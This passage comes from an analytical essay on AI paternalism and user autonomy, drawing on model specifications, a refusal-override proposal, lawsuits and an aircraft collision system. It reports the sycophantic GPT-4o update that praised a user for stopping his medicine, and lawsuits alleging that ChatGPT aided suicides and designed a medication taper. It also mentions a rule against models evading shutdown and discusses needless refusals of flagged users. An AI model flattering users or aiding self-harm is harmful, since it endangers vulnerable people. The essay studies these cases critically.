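The model also had to try to prevent imminent harm, but OpenAI limited how far it could go. If a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house, the model should tell the user to call the emergency services. It would be "overstepping" for the model to contact the police itself.

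Two technical rules cover when a model should ask for confirmation. Before a sensitive or irreversible action, such as sending private data, the model should explain what it is about to do so that the user can give informed consent. But it should not ask about trivial steps, because users might get into the habit of approving everything, including a fatal action.

Under the October 2025 text, the model should do nothing when two root rules conflict. For an AI in charge of a ventilator, doing nothing could mean leaving the machine on or letting its battery run down. This default therefore does not reliably protect the patient's life or his choice.

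OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that put their safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals. Mill also exempted children from his ban on paternalism, so this priority is easy to defend, but it is harder to tell who is a child. OpenAI was starting to use a model that predicts age, and planned to treat users as under 18 when their age was uncertain, while giving adults a way to prove theirs. Some adults would get more protection than they want, but they can correct that mistake, whereas treating a child as an adult could lead to the child's death.

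OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company has few fixed rules and many adjustable defaults. OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. It reserves fixed rules for dangers such as catastrophe and direct physical harm. It also notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions.

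A chatbot usually cannot tell a crisis from a settled wish to die, which is probably the best argument for a fixed rule on self-harm. The argument is weaker for an AI that has looked after one patient for ten years and can ask his doctor to assess him.

The current text dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm still involves firm safety boundaries, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the ban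 on enabling self-harm has probably survived.

OpenAI now warns against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says a model undermines human agency by privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can point out, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Harms rejected an AI that acts on a principal's hidden wishes for much the same reason.

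An angry email is an easy case, however. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard decisions. The passage on paternalism supports letting informed adults make their own mistakes, while a ban on enabling self-harm stops the model from helping with the gravest ones. A root-level ban would take priority, but the company's stated reason for respecting people's choices does not explain where the exception should end.

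The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that the new version also has a section on oversight, which requires the model to remain correctable, make its errors visible and not evade monitoring or shutdown. These requirements do not amount to the preservation reading, since OpenAI can still correct a model after one of its users has died.

OpenAI also moved the rule about limiting side effects, especially irreversible ones, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. This is a small step towards the autonomy reading. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

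All of these rules describe intended behaviour. KIberblick notes OpenAI's own admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How Anthropic and Google differ

Claude's constitution comes closer to the autonomy reading. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic asks the model to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This would cover most solo expeditions, but the ventilator only where patients have a legal right to refuse treatment, as they do under English law.

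Anthropic also has a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions. Helping users harm themselves is not on it, so Claude has to use judgment where OpenAI's model has a fixed rule. Claude is still not free to help with a suicide, because Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using its products to promote self-harm, and the constitution requires Claude to direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

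Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are closer to OpenAI's fixed rule. They list instructions for suicide and other self-harm among the outputs the app should not produce.

The three companies' published reasons for these rules are safety, welfare and respect for choice. None of the companies cites the need to keep the user able to correct the AI, so a model's refusal under any of these policies is not evidence for the preservation reading.

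### Refusals that the user can override

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine may refuse a command if it gives its reasons, and that whether the user can then force it to comply should depend on those reasons. This falls between a fixed rule, which leaves the user no way past a refusal, and a default, which lets the user avoid a refusal altogether.

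| Reason for refusing | Can the user override the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The second and third rows differ because of consent. A user can accept a risk to himself, but workers near an industrial robot cannot accept or reject a risk that its operator takes on their behalf. Premise A4 of the autonomy argument makes the same distinction. A user overrides a safety refusal by showing that he has the authority to do so and accepting liability. Ethical and legal objections require a further dialogue.

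By this table, a patient on a ventilator could have the AI turn the ventilator off after the AI had first refused. But elsewhere in the paper, Slavkovik and colleagues say that the operator should have no choice about whether the AI refuses a command that would directly cause serious harm "to the user or someone else". Their example is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross just as a driver runs a red light.

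The two statements are consistent if the right response depends on what the person knows. The dog's owner has not noticed the car and there is no time to warn him, as with Mill's man on the bridge, whereas the patient knows what will happen and has time to reconsider. But Slavkovik and colleagues do not draw this distinction, so their proposal as written supports both obeying and refusing a lethal order.

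Another difficulty is that they ask whether a machine should refuse a command that endangers a user who accepts the risk, but illustrate this with a medical robot that objects to a surgeon's risky technique. Here the surgeon is the user and the patient is in danger. According to the table, the robot's refusal should probably stand unless the patient has agreed to the risk. When one person operates a machine and another bears the danger, a designer has to decide whose consent counts.

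A user's promise to accept liability works well for minor damage, such as a scratched car, but not for his own death. A dead man cannot be held to his promise, and his family may argue that he was in no condition to make it. The person or company that helps him die may also be committing a crime, whatever he signed. A manufacturer therefore has commercial reasons to prefer a refusal that nobody can override, even if it accepts the argument for letting the user decide.

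### An update that agreed too readily

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. In one widely shared exchange, a user wrote that he had stopped taking his medicines and left his family, whom he blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated him on taking control of his life. The user may have been testing the model, because people were trying to provoke such replies at the time.

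OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

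The man in the exchange reported a decision, and the AI approved of it. He had not ordered the AI to do anything, so the episode is not evidence against obedience. Cora, by contrast, would warn Prince before obeying him, and she has no wish to please him. An AI trained to win approval is badly suited to giving warnings, because people do not enjoy hearing them. The autonomy reading depends on that warning, so the episode counts against any developer that claims to respect users' choices while rewarding agreement.

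The case also shows the value and limits of outside correction. The company could replace the model within days without help from the users who had received bad advice, but it could not restart medicine for anyone who had stopped taking it.

### Lawsuits over deaths and suicide attempts

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a note. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards.

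Both accounts could be partly true. If so, the model gave many warnings and some help in the same series of conversations, and the warnings changed nothing. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This seriously weakens any plan that relies on asking a person the same question over weeks or months.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's later claim over her daughter's death as one of a growing number. In July 2026, Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* reported on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. Because he survived, he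 can give his own account of the conversations.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three further suits, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (KQED, 1 December 2026), his father said that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. When the story was published, the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

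If the father is right, the AI helped create the boy's wish and then failed to challenge it. In that case, deferring to the wish would not have respected his autonomy, and checking whether he understood the consequences would have come too late. His age would also exclude him from Mill's principle and from the adult version of OpenAI's rules.

One lawsuit closely resembles the case of the principal who stops a long-term prescription. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

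Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should have given her information and left definitive advice to a professional. A schedule for reducing a particular patient's dose looks like definitive advice. But simply refusing might not have saved her either. If she was determined to stop, she might have stopped all at once, which is usually more dangerous with these drugs. The safest response was probably to explain that risk, urge her to speak to her doctor before changing anything, and help her arrange an appointment.

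These suits support the case for better warnings, better recognition of distress and stricter treatment of minors. They are weaker evidence against the autonomy reading, because none describes a calm, informed adult who gave an order, heard a full warning, confirmed the order on a later day and then got what he asked for.

### A fortune managed by a trading system

Financial losses raise a different problem, as a dispute over a trading system called K1 shows. According to Bloomberg's *Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* (2019), the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan agreed to let the firm Tyndaris use K1 to manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own and the rest borrowed. K1 scanned news and social media to gauge investor sentiment, predicted movements in American stock futures and sent orders to a broker. It lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

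Li withdrew his money. Tyndaris sued him for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and he countersued for about $23 million, alleging that the firm had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied misleading him.

Li kept full control in the sense that matters for the preservation reading, because he could stop the trading both before and after the loss. His complaint was about the information he had when he agreed to take the risk. Informed confirmation would not have helped if the warning came from a firm that earned fees as long as he stayed invested. Mill saw the same problem in a gambling-house owner who advises people to gamble.

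No later instruction to K1 could cancel the trades that lost the money, but a court could order someone else to repay it. Financial harm is therefore less permanent than death, even when the market never recovers, provided that somebody is at fault and can pay. But a man who bets his savings after a full and honest warning would have nobody to sue.

### An aircraft that overrules its pilot

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that can overrule the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. It is mainly for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. In 2016, it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had passed out and was diving towards the ground while his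 instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

The system acts so late because its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and then not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, when there is strong evidence that the pilot does not intend the collision.

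A conscious pilot can still override the recovery, which matters because pulling up could be dangerous if the map or the sensors are wrong. The override also means the system cannot stop a pilot who is determined to crash. Harms's intelligent saw similarly lets a user disable the safety stop.

This is the best working example of limited protection. The system interferes when someone has stopped giving meaningful instructions, so it seldom has to disobey one. An AI could likewise protect a principal who has fainted or who plainly does not know about a danger, but the example gives it no authority to overrule a patient who is awake, informed and still asking.

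The system can also calculate from physics when a crash is almost certain, whereas a chatbot has no comparable way to calculate that a conversation is about to end in a death.

### What incident reports leave out

The cases differ most in who could correct the system and whether that person was the one in danger.

| Case | Who instructed the system | Who could correct it | What it did | Could the harm be undone? |
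|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users | OpenAI, which withdrew the update | Praised a user for stopping medicine | Probably, by restarting in time |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | A 16-year-old user | OpenAI | Allegedly gave help; OpenAI says it urged him to seek help | No |
| Epilepsy suit | The patient, apparently | OpenAI | Allegedly designed a tapering schedule | Only before she died |
| K1 trading system | An investor | The investor and the firm | Lost over $20 million in a day | Only through compensation |
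| Aircraft recovery system | The pilot, until he passed out | A conscious pilot, and the engineers | Pulled the aircraft up | It prevented the harm |

None of these cases involved an endangered person who was the only one able to correct the system, so the record contains no real test of the situation in which the preservation reading fully applies.

Public cases are also a biased sample. A death after a chatbot complied can lead to a lawsuit and a news story, but nobody files a report when a chatbot respects an informed choice and nothing goes wrong. Harm from refusal may never appear in any record, for example when a patient cannot get a plain answer about his medicine, or a person in despair receives a stock reply and closes the window. Even a full transcript cannot show what the person would have done if the AI had answered differently.

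OpenAI's usage figures give some idea of how many cases never reach a court. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. The estimate does not show how many of these people were in immediate danger, felt better after the conversation or later harmed themselves.

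The low percentage also makes it hard to refuse accurately. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of the users with such signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about one flagged user in eight would have shown the signs. If the AI refused every flagged user, most of the people it refused would not have needed protection. A question or an offer of support would inconvenience them much less.

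Developers hold records that could fill part of this gap. They could randomly sample conversations in which a user insisted after a warning, have independent clinicians review them, and follow up with users who consented. Without such a study, the number of lawsuits cannot show whether deference does more harm than refusal.
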